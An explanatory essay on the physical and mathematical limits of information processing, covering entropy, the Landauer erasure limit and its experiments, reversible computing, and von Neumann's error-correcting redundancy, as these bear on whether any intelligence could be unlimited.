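# Physical and theoretical limits on information processing, and whether any intelligence could be unlimited

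## What an unlimited intelligence would have to be able to do

Physics, engineering and mathematics limit how any system can store, move or change information, whether the system is a brain, a microchip or a hypothetical planet-sized machine. Some of these limits concern heat, speed or storage, and some would remain even for a machine with endless time and energy. They bear on whether a single intelligence could have unlimited capacity to transform information, and on what a forecaster may conclude if it could not.

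Limits on information processing apply to intelligence only if intelligence involves processing information. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the physics of very large computers, holds that everything intelligent beings do is information processing, including art and emotion. But even if there is more to a mind than that, a mind that has to remember things, compare them and act on the result is subject to whatever limits memory, comparison and signalling.

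### Bits, entropy and operations

The standard measure of information comes from telephone engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) ignored the meaning of messages and considered only how many different messages a sender could have chosen. A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A relay, which is a switch with two stable positions, stores one bit. Each additional relay doubles the number of joint positions, so N relays have 2^N positions and store N bits. Weaver's introduction to Shannon's theory gives the example of 16 equally likely alternatives, which amount to 4 bits because 2^4 = 16. The measure uses a logarithm because two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, although the number of patterns they can hold together is the square of the number for one card.

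Entropy is the logarithm of the number of states a system could be in. If the states are equally likely and the logarithm has base 2, entropy is simply the number of bits it takes to say which state is the actual one. If they are not, each state counts according to its probability p, and the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all states. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since its result is seldom a surprise. Physicists use the same quantity in other units: S = k ln W, where W is the number of accessible states and k is Boltzmann's constant. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, divides S by k ln 2 to get back to bits, and so reads the greatest entropy a lump of matter can have as the size of the largest memory anyone could make from it. (The memory of a working computer is in one definite state, so its entropy at that moment is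 zero. The maximum entropy measures the room available.)

An operation is a single step that changes one or a few bits by a fixed rule. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. AND takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. FANOUT copies a bit. Engineers can combine these three operations to build any rule that takes bits to bits.

Transforming information means applying a rule that fixes an output for every input a system could receive. Adding two one-digit binary numbers is about the smallest useful example.

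| X | Y | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 | 0 | 01 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

The left digit of the output is X AND Y. The right digit is NOT (X AND Y) AND NOT (NOT X AND NOT Y), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The adder takes three ANDs, four NOTs and three FANOUTs. The adder also loses information. Four equally likely inputs carry 2 bits, but the entropy of the output is only 1.5 bits because two of the inputs produce the same output, 01. Anyone who sees 01 cannot tell which input was the 1. A step whose input cannot be recovered from its output is logically irreversible, and such losses release a minimum amount of heat, the Landauer limit.

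*Computational capacity of the universe* starts from the claim that all physical systems register information merely by existing and process it by changing over time, which makes even a falling stone a kind of computer. Sandberg's definition is more useful here because it requires that the system can map one arbitrary stored pattern into another with high reliability. The stone doesn't meet this requirement because it carries out only the mapping that gravity dictates, while a computer's user can choose the mapping.

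### Five ways of being unlimited

A processor could be unlimited in its repertoire, rate, capacity, reliability or duration. The table compares a cheap calculator with a universal computer, an idealised machine that can follow any step-by-step procedure once it is given the program.

| Respect | What it measures | Eight-digit pocket calculator | Universal computer, as mathematicians define it |
|---|---|---|---|
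| Repertoire | which transformations it can do | arithmetic | everything a step-by-step procedure can do |
| Rate | how fast | set by its chip | left open |
| Capacity | on how much stored information | about 27 bits on the display | as much as the program needs |
| Reliability | with how few errors | very few | none, by assumption |
| Duration | for how long | until the battery dies | for ever, by assumption |

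Even if engineers could speed up the calculator without limit, rid it of every error and stop it wearing out, it still couldn't sort a list of names. Running forever would add little, because a machine that has N possible states, follows a fixed rule and receives no input must return to an earlier state within N steps, and from then on it repeats itself. Eight digits allow 100 million states, so at a million steps per second, a calculator with no other memory would start repeating itself within 100 seconds.

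A universal computer can still fall short of unlimited intelligence by being slow. It can carry out any step-by-step procedure, although some problems cannot be solved this way. A clerk with a rulebook and enough paper can carry out the same procedures, but might need a century for what a phone does in a second. Chip designers routinely trade versatility against speed and efficiency. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that special-purpose circuits sped up the simulation of biological molecules 100-fold and made video decoding 500 times as efficient, but often cannot adapt to new algorithms.

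A machine can also do well in one of the remaining respects and badly in another. Lloyd considers a memory of 10²³ bits, roughly one for every atom in a few grams of matter. A machine that read it one bit at a time, at 10¹² bits per second, would need thousands of years, so a machine can have an enormous memory and still read it too slowly to be useful. He also treats the collision of two heavy nuclei in a particle accelerator as a computation. Each operation takes about 10⁻²⁹ seconds, but the collision lasts only 10⁻²⁵ seconds, which allows about ten thousand operations. A machine that errs on average once in a million steps has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million steps without an error, and a chance of about one in 22,000 of completing ten million. Its answer therefore becomes less reliable the longer it runs, unless something corrects the errors along the way.

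The list leaves out energy because the five respects describe performance, and energy is one of its causes: computing faster and removing errors both require it. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, a paper on where in the universe computation could take place, sort by cause, which is also sensible. They name capacity, energy and physical substrate as the three main constraints, and count rate as part of capacity.

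### What it would take to lift a limit

People use the word "limit" for things that differ a great deal in how firmly they hold.

A limit of technology comes from the way people currently build something, and a better design removes it. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and no lens can focus light of a given wavelength to an arbitrarily small spot. For the 193-nanometre lasers then in use, Markov puts the smallest printable feature at the wavelength divided by 2.8, or about 69 nanometres. Yet manufacturers used those lasers for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations of chips, and later for the 14-nanometre one. They changed the angle of the illumination and deliberately distorted the mask (the stencil through which the light passes) so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. The old calculation had wrongly assumed that the mask must look like the circuit. Technological forecasts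 can also be too optimistic. Early industry estimates put processors of the 45-nanometre generation at 10 gigahertz, but the real ones ran at 3 to 4. Lloyd calls Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every two years, "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

A limit of natural law holds for every design, because it follows from a well-tested theory. For example, no signal can travel faster than light, and a system's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second. Only new physics would overturn such a limit, such as an observation that relativity or quantum mechanics could not explain. More often, someone discovers that the limit was stated too broadly. John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off heat, and Rolf Landauer later showed that only irreversible operations must. Limits of natural law can also be correct but of little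 practical use. Markov notes that two estimates from basic physics allowed Moore's law to continue for another 150 and 600 years, when the industry's roadmap allowed only 10 to 20.

Mathematical limits follow from definitions and proof. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever finish. Neither faster hardware nor quantum physics helps. An error in the proof would overturn the result, and a machine that did something other than follow a finite procedure step by step might escape it. But the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs. Programmers settle the question for particular programs whenever they review each other's code, as Markov points out. Some famous mathematical limits are still conjectures. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check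 but slow to find (the P ≠ NP conjecture), but one sufficiently clever algorithm would refute this.

### Unlimited, or merely vast

A system is unlimited in some respect if it can exceed any number one names. A system far above human level may still have a ceiling. Lloyd's bound for a one-kilogram computer, for example, is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, which is very large but finite. A machine can also far outperform people in a single respect without exotic physics. The essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a maximum firing rate of about 100 times per second for neurons and a cycle time of about a nanosecond for a microprocessor, which makes the chip's basic cycle about ten million times as fast.

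Arguments about AI often confuse intelligence far beyond the human level with unlimited intelligence. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting about hypothetical minds that draw their energy from the surroundings of giant black holes. It recounts the statistician I. J. Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines would set off a feedback loop and carry intelligence "vastly beyond human levels". It later says that for a well-integrated mind "there may in fact be no limit to the maximum size of a brain", provided its architecture can cope with ever longer signal delays. Good's claim could be true even if the claim about size is false. Physics bounds every computer, but that gives sceptics no reason to think that machines will stay near human level. Nor would enthusiasts prove that a machine could solve any problem put to it by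 showing that it could outthink all of humanity.

A system that is always finite but never stops growing is an intermediate case between limited and unlimited intelligence. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, holds that any agent that could physically exist has finite memory, finite computing power and a finite channel to its surroundings, since an unbounded agent would need infinite energy and infinite extent. Li offers this more as a starting point than as a derived result. It is hard to dispute for any given moment, but it leaves out growth over time. A machine that added one bit of memory every century forever would always hold a finite amount of information, yet would eventually exceed any fixed limit. It is much harder to determine whether the universe has the room and energy for such growth than whether anything can be infinite today.

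### One processor or many

Adding computers increases the total amount of computation they can do, and this could continue for as long as materials lasted. But an intelligence enlarged this way might not remain a single thinker. At least three properties seem relevant to whether it would.

One requirement is shared memory, which means each part can act on what the other parts have recorded. Memory can be shared to varying degrees, and sharing it gets harder with distance. Markov's catalogue of limits includes the CAP theorem, which applies to data spread over several machines. When the link between the machines fails, they must either refuse some requests or risk answering from records that no longer agree.

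An unlimited intelligence would also need its parts to communicate fast enough to make joint decisions. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time one processing step takes. The ratio is between 0.1 and 10 for the human brain and about 0.3 for a microprocessor. To keep it near 1 with signals travelling at the speed of light, a machine with nanosecond steps can be no more than centimetres across, and one about the size of the Earth can take only 25 steps per second. Even a small machine can have a much higher ratio if its steps are fast enough. In Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which would fill a litre, a bit could flip about 10¹⁰ times while a signal crossed from one side to the other.

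A high ratio need not break a system up. The same essay allows that tightly synchronised parts could form a larger whole by exchanging results on a slower timescale, and Curtis and colleagues sketch a similar design, with fast local processes beneath slow global reasoning. They also suggest that signal delay may matter more than available power in determining whether such a system is a single intelligence or a loose federation. Much depends on how quickly the whole system has to make decisions, since one that made a joint decision every thousand years could be light-years across.

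Common aims matter too. Two chess programs can run on one chip, with the same memory and almost no delay between them, and still be opponents. The staff of a well-run company share one purpose but have many separate memories. Curtis and colleagues think that coherence in something as large as a swarm of machines around a black hole would take "extraordinary continuity of purpose across tens of thousands of years", because the builders could only assemble it bit by bit. Without that, they expect something closer to an ecosystem, whose members sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete. So the question is whether a single creature could keep a shared memory, timely communication and common aims while its powers grew without limit, or whether beyond some size it would become a population.

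## The heat cost of erasing one bit

The Landauer limit is the minimum heat, on average, that a computer must release when it erases a bit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. The limit came from a nineteenth-century puzzle about the second law of thermodynamics, which is that the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. This law explains why a lukewarm gas never separates on its own into a hot half and a cold half.

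### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

In 1867, James Clerk Maxwell imagined two vessels of gas at the same temperature, joined by a small hole, and a being who watched the molecules and could open or close the hole without effort. By letting slow molecules through in one direction and fast ones in the other, the being would make one vessel hotter and the other colder. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, although nobody had done any work. In a letter that Kastner (2025) reproduces in *Maxwell's Demon*, a history of the problem, Maxwell wrote that people can't do this, "not being clever enough". Physicists later called the being a demon, and argued for more than a century about whether being clever enough would let it succeed.

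In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the demon to a machine simple enough to calculate with. A box at a steady temperature contains a single molecule. The operator slides a partition into the middle, finds out which half the molecule is in, and records the answer in a one-bit memory. The operator then attaches a weight to the partition so that the weight rises as the partition moves towards the empty half. The molecule bounces against the partition and pushes it that way, taking heat from the surroundings as it does so. When the molecule can move through the whole box again, the cycle can restart.

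A one-molecule gas in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V. As it expands from half the box to the whole box, it does kT ln 2 of work, found by adding up pressure times change in volume. Turning that heat entirely into work each cycle would violate the second law, so some step must use at least as much work as the engine gains. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, a review, describes an experiment that confirmed the gain. Koski and colleagues built an engine with an electron as the molecule and two tiny metal islands as the halves of the box, and at about 0.1 kelvin they extracted nearly kT ln 2 of work for each bit.

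For decades, physicists usually attributed the entropy increase to the measurement. Léon Brillouin argued that the demon has to use energy on light to see the molecule. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), Charles Bennett finds Szilard's own paper ambiguous: Szilard mostly attributes the increase to measurement, but in his detailed mathematics at the end, the entropy rises when the memory is reset. Bennett himself had argued that resetting is responsible. A measurement only copies the molecule's position into a blank memory, and an ideal device can do that without dissipating energy. But after each cycle the memory holds "left" or "right", and the operator has to reset it to blank before using it again. Resetting it takes kT ln 2 of work, exactly as much as the engine produced.

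### Landauer's derivation

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, reached this cost in 1961 by asking about computers. Szilard's box can serve as a memory, with 0 for a molecule on the left and 1 for a molecule on the right. To erase the bit, the operator has to leave the molecule on the left wherever it was before. One way is to remove the partition, push a piston in slowly from the right until the molecule has only the left half, and put the partition back. The piston works against the same pressure as before:

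W = ∫ (kT/V) dV from half the box to the whole box = kT ln 2

The molecule is no hotter afterwards, so all of this work has gone into the surroundings as heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 = 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and multiplying by ln 2 (0.693) gives 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule would be enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Landauer's argument in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* applies beyond the gas example to any device, whatever it is made of, in which each physical state that stands for 0 has a matching state that stands for 1. A reset halves the number of states the device could be in, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, this means the device must release at least kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings.

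He also gave a mechanical version. A ball lies in one of two valleys with a ridge between them. Someone who knows which valley it is in can push it over the ridge if necessary and recover the energy by braking it on the way down. A computer's circuits, however, apply the same push whatever the data. Without friction, no single push can bring the ball to rest in the right-hand valley from both starting points. If one could, the same motion run backwards would have one starting point and two outcomes, which is impossible under the laws of mechanics. With friction, a single push can work, because friction removes the trace of where the ball came from.

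The same calculation applies to any operation that loses information. With random inputs, the one-digit adder takes in 2 bits and outputs 1.5, so each addition must release at least half the Landauer limit, or about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat.

### What the limit does not cover

The limit applies to losing information, but not to most other computer operations. It sets no minimum heat for a NOT operation, for copying data into a blank register, or for clearing one of two copies known to be identical, because each of these steps can be undone. It also sets no minimum for storing a bit.

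The minimum heat released by erasing a bit depends on how much information the bit carries. A bit that is 1 nine times in ten carries only 0.47 bits of information, so in principle erasing it could release as little as 0.47 of the usual minimum. But Landauer pointed out that this saving requires a procedure designed around what is known about the data. A standard reset circuit releases the full amount even when the bit's value is recorded elsewhere in the machine. The minimum is also lower if the reset is allowed to fail sometimes. For a reset that succeeds with probability p, it is kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which is only 0.19 kT when the reset works four times in five.

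Heat is the usual way to get rid of the entropy, but not the only one. Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett showed in 2011 that an eraser could use angular momentum instead of energy, by disordering a supply of aligned spins. Erasing more bits would eventually use up the aligned spins, and they would have to be realigned.

The limit is also proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 3 kelvin can release a hundredth of the heat it would at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. This saves energy overall only if the computer's surroundings are cold too. If a perfect refrigerator moved the heat from the cold memory into a room at 300 kelvin, the room would still receive kT ln 2 per bit, where T is the room's temperature, the same amount as if the memory had been at room temperature.

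### The barrier that keeps a bit in place

A bit that takes little energy to erase may also be easy to lose. The surrounding atoms constantly jostle the memory, and if an energy barrier of height E separates 0 from 1, the chance that any one jostle flips the bit is roughly exp(−E/kT). A chance of one in a million requires a barrier of about 14 kT, and one in 10¹⁵ requires about 35 kT.

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives figures that test this rule. In the experiment, a laser created two resting places for a microscopic silica bead in water. The bead crossed a barrier of about 8 kT roughly once every 3,000 seconds, and a barrier of 2.2 kT about once every 10 seconds. The exponential rule predicts a ratio of about 330 between the two times, and the measured ratio is 300. A modest increase in barrier height therefore makes the bead much more stable.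 By the same rule, a barrier of 40 kT would hold it in place for several billion years.

A reliable bit needs a barrier of at least 35 or 40 kT, but switching it need not waste that much energy. The barrier energy can be recovered, as with the ball that someone brakes on its way downhill, or the operator can lower the barrier before moving the bit and raise it again afterwards. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports a logically reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT that dissipated only 0.01 kT. Ordinary electronic circuits, however, discard the energy of each signal. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, put the loss at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation for a recent transistor, some 35,000 times the Landauer limit.

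### Measuring the limit

Nobody tested the limit directly for fifty years, because 10⁻²¹ joules is far too little heat to measure with a thermometer. Experimenters eventually tested it by tracking a particle as it moved under known forces and calculating the heat from its path.

Bérut and colleagues first published their test in 2012. Their bead was two micrometres across, and its two resting places, representing 0 and 1, were about a micrometre apart. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the barrier dropped to 2.2 kT, then moved the water cell so that the drag of the water pushed the bead towards 0 with steadily increasing force. They then stopped the push and restored the barrier. They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting. Slower erasures released less heat, and the average approached 0.72 kT for very slow ones, compared with the predicted 0.693 kT.

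The agreement is good, but the experiment had weaknesses. The bead ended in the correct place in at most about 95 per cent of runs, because it could still escape while the barrier was rising. The published average covers only the runs in which the bead was in the correct place when the push stopped. The team also did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which they argued should average to zero. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, attributes the incomplete erasure to a lack of full control over the shape of the energy landscape.

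Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, controlled the energy landscape by simulating it. A camera located a 200-nanometre fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer applied the electric force that the chosen landscape would exert at that position. The barrier was 13 kT, high enough to rule out accidental hops. The average work for slow erasure was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. In a control run, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the landscape, so the particle could end up on either side and the number of possible states stayed at two. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT of work. The control is the most persuasive result in this literature because the two procedures differ in little besides whether they reduce two possible states to one.

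In both experiments, single erasures sometimes released less heat than the limit, and some even absorbed heat from the surroundings, when the random motion of the water happened to push the particle the right way. The average over many runs still stays above the limit.

Both experiments also found that faster erasure releases more heat, with the excess over the limit inversely proportional to the time taken. For the bead in the laser trap, the excess was about 8 kT divided by the time in seconds, so an erasure lasting 10 seconds released roughly 1.5 kT in total, and one lasting 5 seconds about 2.3 kT. For the particle in the feedback trap, which had to travel five times as far, the excess was about 20 kT divided by the time in seconds. The excess thus depends on how quickly a given bit can move between its states, and a smaller bit that moves faster can be erased quickly with little excess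 heat. Rocco Gaudenzi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with molecular magnets at 1 kelvin, which they erased quickly while releasing an amount of heat close to the limit.

Other groups have tested devices closer to real memory. Jeongmin Hong and colleagues (2016) used a laser probe to measure the energy lost in resetting nanomagnets, the kind of element that stores data on a magnetic disk. They found a loss of 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, about 45 per cent above the limit. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (Neri and López-Suárez, 2016) reports heat close to the limit in a micro-mechanical device and relates that heat to the probability that the reset fails.

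Quantum systems seem to obey the same rule. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), a theoretical defence of the principle, cites an experiment that confirmed it with a single atom. In 2025 Stefan Aimet and colleagues tested a system of many interacting particles, a pair of ultracold atomic clouds. They switched off the coupling between the clouds and reconstructed how energy and entropy then moved between one part of the system and the rest. The results matched the theory. The experiment tested the general balance between information and heat but did not erase a stored bit, so it is weaker evidence for the figure of kT ln 2 than the bead experiments are.

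### Norton's objection

The philosopher of physics John Norton thinks that nobody has properly proved Landauer's principle. He and John Earman first presented a dilemma. If the demon is an ordinary physical system, the second law already applies to it, and the principle adds nothing. If the second law does not apply to the demon, no principle about information will stop it. Bennett considers this the best objection and largely concedes it. He accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but defends it as an explanation of why the demon gains nothing overall.

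In *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005), Norton attacked the derivation itself. A bit in a working computer is definitely either 0 or 1, even if nobody knows which, and doesn't wander between the two. The derivation assigns it the entropy of a bit that does wander, so Norton argues that the k ln 2 of entropy that erasure supposedly removes was never there.

Bennett had answered a similar point before Norton's paper appeared. He agrees that a bit with a definite value has no entropy to remove. But an eraser that works regardless of the value must at some moment lower the barrier, and the bit then spreads into twice as much room without doing any work, like a gas leaking into an empty vessel. That creates k ln 2 of entropy, and the eraser has to do work to squeeze the bit back. The experiments support him. Bérut and colleagues began every run with the bead in a known position, used a procedure that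 did not depend on this knowledge, and still measured about kT ln 2 of heat.

Earman and Norton proposed a demon that would erase its memory without lowering the barrier. It has two separate routines, one for "left" and one for "right", that each return the memory to its starting state. Each routine can be undone, so neither should have to release heat. Bennett replied that both routines end by jumping to the same instruction, after which nothing in the machine shows which of them it ran. The machine loses the bit and releases the heat at that jump, where the two paths merge.

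Norton's later argument, in *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), is harder to dismiss. He holds that the theory's idealised steps, such as expanding a one-molecule gas infinitely slowly, leave out the random jostling of the apparatus. A piston light enough to respond to one molecule would shake roughly as violently as the molecule. To make any step at this scale finish reliably, a machine would have to use energy that the theory omits. The bead experiments cannot settle this because they measure only the work done on the particle, not the vastly greater energy used by the laser, camera and computer.

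Kastner disputes a different step. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025), a tutorial, treats the demon as already defeated, but Kastner thinks the standard account defeats it at the wrong step. That account lets the demon learn a molecule's position and speed without releasing heat, whereas the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics limits how precisely both can be known. On this view, measurement unavoidably releases heat.

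No critic has described a working device that erases random bits while releasing less than kT ln 2 of heat per bit on average. If Norton's argument about jostling or Kastner's about measurement is right, processing information releases more heat than Landauer thought. So although the proof is open to dispute, the dispute gives little reason to think an intelligence could run without releasing heat.

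### Computing without erasing

A more promising way round the limit is to avoid logically irreversible operations. Landauer considered this in 1961 and described a gate with three inputs and three outputs that computes AND and also keeps enough of its input to undo the step. But a machine made of such gates would fill up with unwanted intermediate results, and erasing them would release as much heat as the gates had saved. He concluded that a reversible machine would not be useful in the normal sense.

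Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to clear the intermediate results without erasing them. His machine has three tapes. It first computes the answer, recording every step on a history tape. It then copies the answer onto a third tape, which starts blank, so the copying overwrites nothing. Finally, it runs the computation backwards, using the history to undo each step and blanking each record as it goes.

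| | Working tape | History tape | Output tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | input | blank | blank |
| After computing | answer | record of every step | blank |
| After copying | answer | record of every step | answer |
| After running backwards | input | blank | answer |

The machine ends with the question and the answer and nothing else. (Yves Lecerf had published a reversible machine in 1963, but hardly anyone noticed.)

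The method takes extra time and memory. For a job of v steps, Bennett's machine takes about 4v steps, because it splits each original step in two and goes through the whole job once in each direction. The history tape needs v + 1 squares, so a computation of 10¹² steps that originally needed a million squares of memory would need a million times as much for its history alone. Bennett reduced this by dividing the job into segments and clearing the history after each, leaving only a snapshot of the memory from which the next segment can start. If a snapshot takes s squares, the best division needs about 2√(vs) squares of temporary storage. In the example this is 2 × 10⁹ squares, a 500-fold saving, but the machine has to do everything twice more. Nesting segments within larger segments might shrink the storage further, until it grew only with the logarithm of v, but the running time could then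 grow as v².

Logical reversibility makes low heat possible, but the hardware must also be driven by only a weak force. Bennett imagined a computer that works like a chemical reaction, moving randomly forwards and backwards through its steps with a slight push forwards. If the push supplies energy ε per step, where ε is less than kT, the computer advances at a fraction ε/kT of its top speed, so a machine that dissipated a hundredth of kT per step would run a hundred times slower. The same model gives another way to understand the Landauer limit. In an ordinary computer each state has on average about two possible predecessors, so a machine that drifts backwards can enter states it never passed through, and preventing this takes about kT ln 2 of energy per step. A reversible computer avoids this problem because each state has exactly one predecessor.

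Something similar happens in living cells, where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA takes reversible steps and would run backwards if the concentrations of the surrounding chemicals changed enough. Yet cells generally use 5 to 50 kT per step to handle genetic information, well above the theoretical minimum, presumably because slower copying would expose them to damage and competition.

Engineers have so far shown that the principle works in components, and reversible hardware in 2026 is still closer to a laboratory demonstration than to a competitor for ordinary chips. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* describes a test in which researchers moved charge slowly through a resistor and lost much less energy than kT ln 2 when the transfer erased nothing. Naoki Takeuchi, Yuki Yamanashi and Nobuyuki Yoshikawa built a reversible logic gate from superconducting circuits in 2014, and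 in 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a silicon chip that returns part of its switching energy to the power supply. A useful computer would need billions of such gates, plus a clock and power supply that waste almost no energy, which is far harder to engineer than a single gate.

Even a perfect reversible computer would sometimes have to erase information. Bennett's method erases the intermediate results but keeps the input, so each new problem adds to what the machine has to store. An intelligence with a finite memory that kept observing the world would eventually have to erase an old bit for every new bit it stored. At a million new bits per second and 300 kelvin, this would take only 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts, but the machine would need that power for as long as it kept observing. It would also have to erase the randomness introduced by its own errors, which would take kT ln 2 of energy per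 bit.

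## A reliable computer made of unreliable parts

Raising the energy barrier around a bit makes accidental flips rarer but never impossible, so a machine that runs long enough without error correction will make mistakes. Engineers first learned to correct errors in messages. Correcting them in a computer is harder because the parts that do the correcting can also fail.

### Messages through a noisy channel

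Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes and above which no code can. Simply repeating a message also reduces errors, but making them ever rarer this way takes ever more repetition, until hardly any new information gets through.

For a channel that flips each bit with probability p, the capacity in bits per use is

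C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Shannon's example is a line that carries 1,000 bits per second and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Its capacity is 919 bits per second rather than 990, because locating the errors would take another 81 bits per second, which is 1,000 × H(0.01). If the noise flipped half the bits, 500 would still arrive correct by luck, but the capacity would be zero because tossing a coin at the receiving end would do as well.

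At p = 0.11, the two terms of H(p) are 0.350 and 0.150, so the capacity is almost exactly half a bit per use. A thousand uses can carry nearly 500 bits with almost no errors. Sending every bit three times and taking the majority would carry only 333 bits, with 3.4 per cent of them wrong.

The formula comes from counting. In a block of 1,000 bits, this channel flips about 110, and there are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ ways to choose which. Each block sent can therefore arrive as any of about 2⁵⁰⁰ likely blocks. Only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different blocks exist, so there is room for about 2⁵⁰⁰ messages whose likely received versions don't overlap, which means a block can carry about 500 bits of information. Shannon picked the blocks at random and showed that the average error rate goes to zero as they get longer, though longer blocks also mean longer delays. His proof showed that good codes exist, but he did not construct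 one, and engineers only came close to the limit with practical codes in the 1990s.

The theorem assumes that the sender and the receiver encode and decode without mistakes. A computer made of unreliable parts cannot meet this assumption, because every part that checks the others can also fail.

### When the voter can fail too

John von Neumann addressed this problem in lectures at the California Institute of Technology. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) starts with a single memory element that refreshes its bit every cycle and gets it wrong with probability ε. A bit that starts out correct is correct after s cycles with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. If ε is one in a thousand, that probability falls to 57 per cent after a thousand cycles, which is little better than a guess. Gács (1986) concludes more generally that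 information stored anywhere in a computation decays, so the machine has to maintain it actively.

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³, giving a total of 3p² − 2p³. If p is 1 per cent and the voter itself never fails, the probability of error falls to 0.03 per cent. Voting again on three such results reduces it to less than one in three million.

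But the voter is also a component. If it gives the opposite of the correct majority with probability ε, the final answer is wrong either when the copies mislead a working voter or when the voter fails on good copies:

f(p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

The answer can never be more reliable than the voter. If the voter's error rate, ε, is 1 per cent, repeated rounds of voting reduce an initial error rate of 10 per cent to 3.7, then 1.4, then 1.06 per cent, and the rate settles at 1.03 per cent.

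Voting helps only if f(p) is less than p. The difference between them factorises:

f(p) − p = (1 − 2p) [(1 − 2ε)p² − (1 − 2ε)p + ε]

For any p below ½, the factor (1 − 2p) is positive, so voting reduces the error only if the bracket is negative. The bracket is smallest at p = ½, where it equals (6ε − 1)/4. If ε is 1/6 or more, that minimum is zero or positive, so the bracket is positive for every smaller p. Voting then makes the answer less reliable however good the copies are, and repeated voting moves the chance of error toward ½.

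| Error rate of the voter | Error rate at which repeated voting settles |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 16.7% (1/6) or more | 50% |

A whole computer is harder to protect than a single bit. A vote can correct errors because its three inputs should agree, but the inputs to a computing gate may properly differ, and an error in any one of them can make the output wrong. Errors therefore accumulate over computing steps. By alternating these steps with votes, von Neumann proved that reliable computation is possible for ε below 0.73 per cent. He suspected that the fundamental limit was higher, at 1/6.

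Almost forty years later, Hajek and Weller (1991) confirmed this in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, but only for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output feeds just one other gate. They proved that formulas of three-input gates can compute reliably at any error rate below 1/6, but that no choice of gates works at 1/6. Their construction requires gates that fail at a precisely known rate. For gates that might fail less often than specified, they could only cite a proof that rates up to about 8.4 per cent are tolerable.

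Gates with more inputs can tolerate more noise. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives the exact limit, again for formulas, which works out at 23 per cent for five inputs, 27 per cent for seven and about 44 per cent for 101. A real gate with 101 inputs would probably also fail more often, so this gain may be hard to achieve.

These thresholds are error rates per operation, and they are surprisingly high. In principle, a machine with enough parts could carry out any computation even if each part failed once in a hundred operations.

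### What redundancy costs

Von Neumann's simplest construction triples the circuit for every additional layer of gates, so a calculation 160 layers deep would need 3¹⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁶, times as many parts. He therefore designed another method, multiplexing, which needs far fewer parts. It replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires. The bundle counts as 1 if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on, and as 0 if at most 7 per cent are on. After each computing step, another layer of gates compares randomly chosen wires and pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off. The final answer can be more reliable than any single gate because no single gate produces it.

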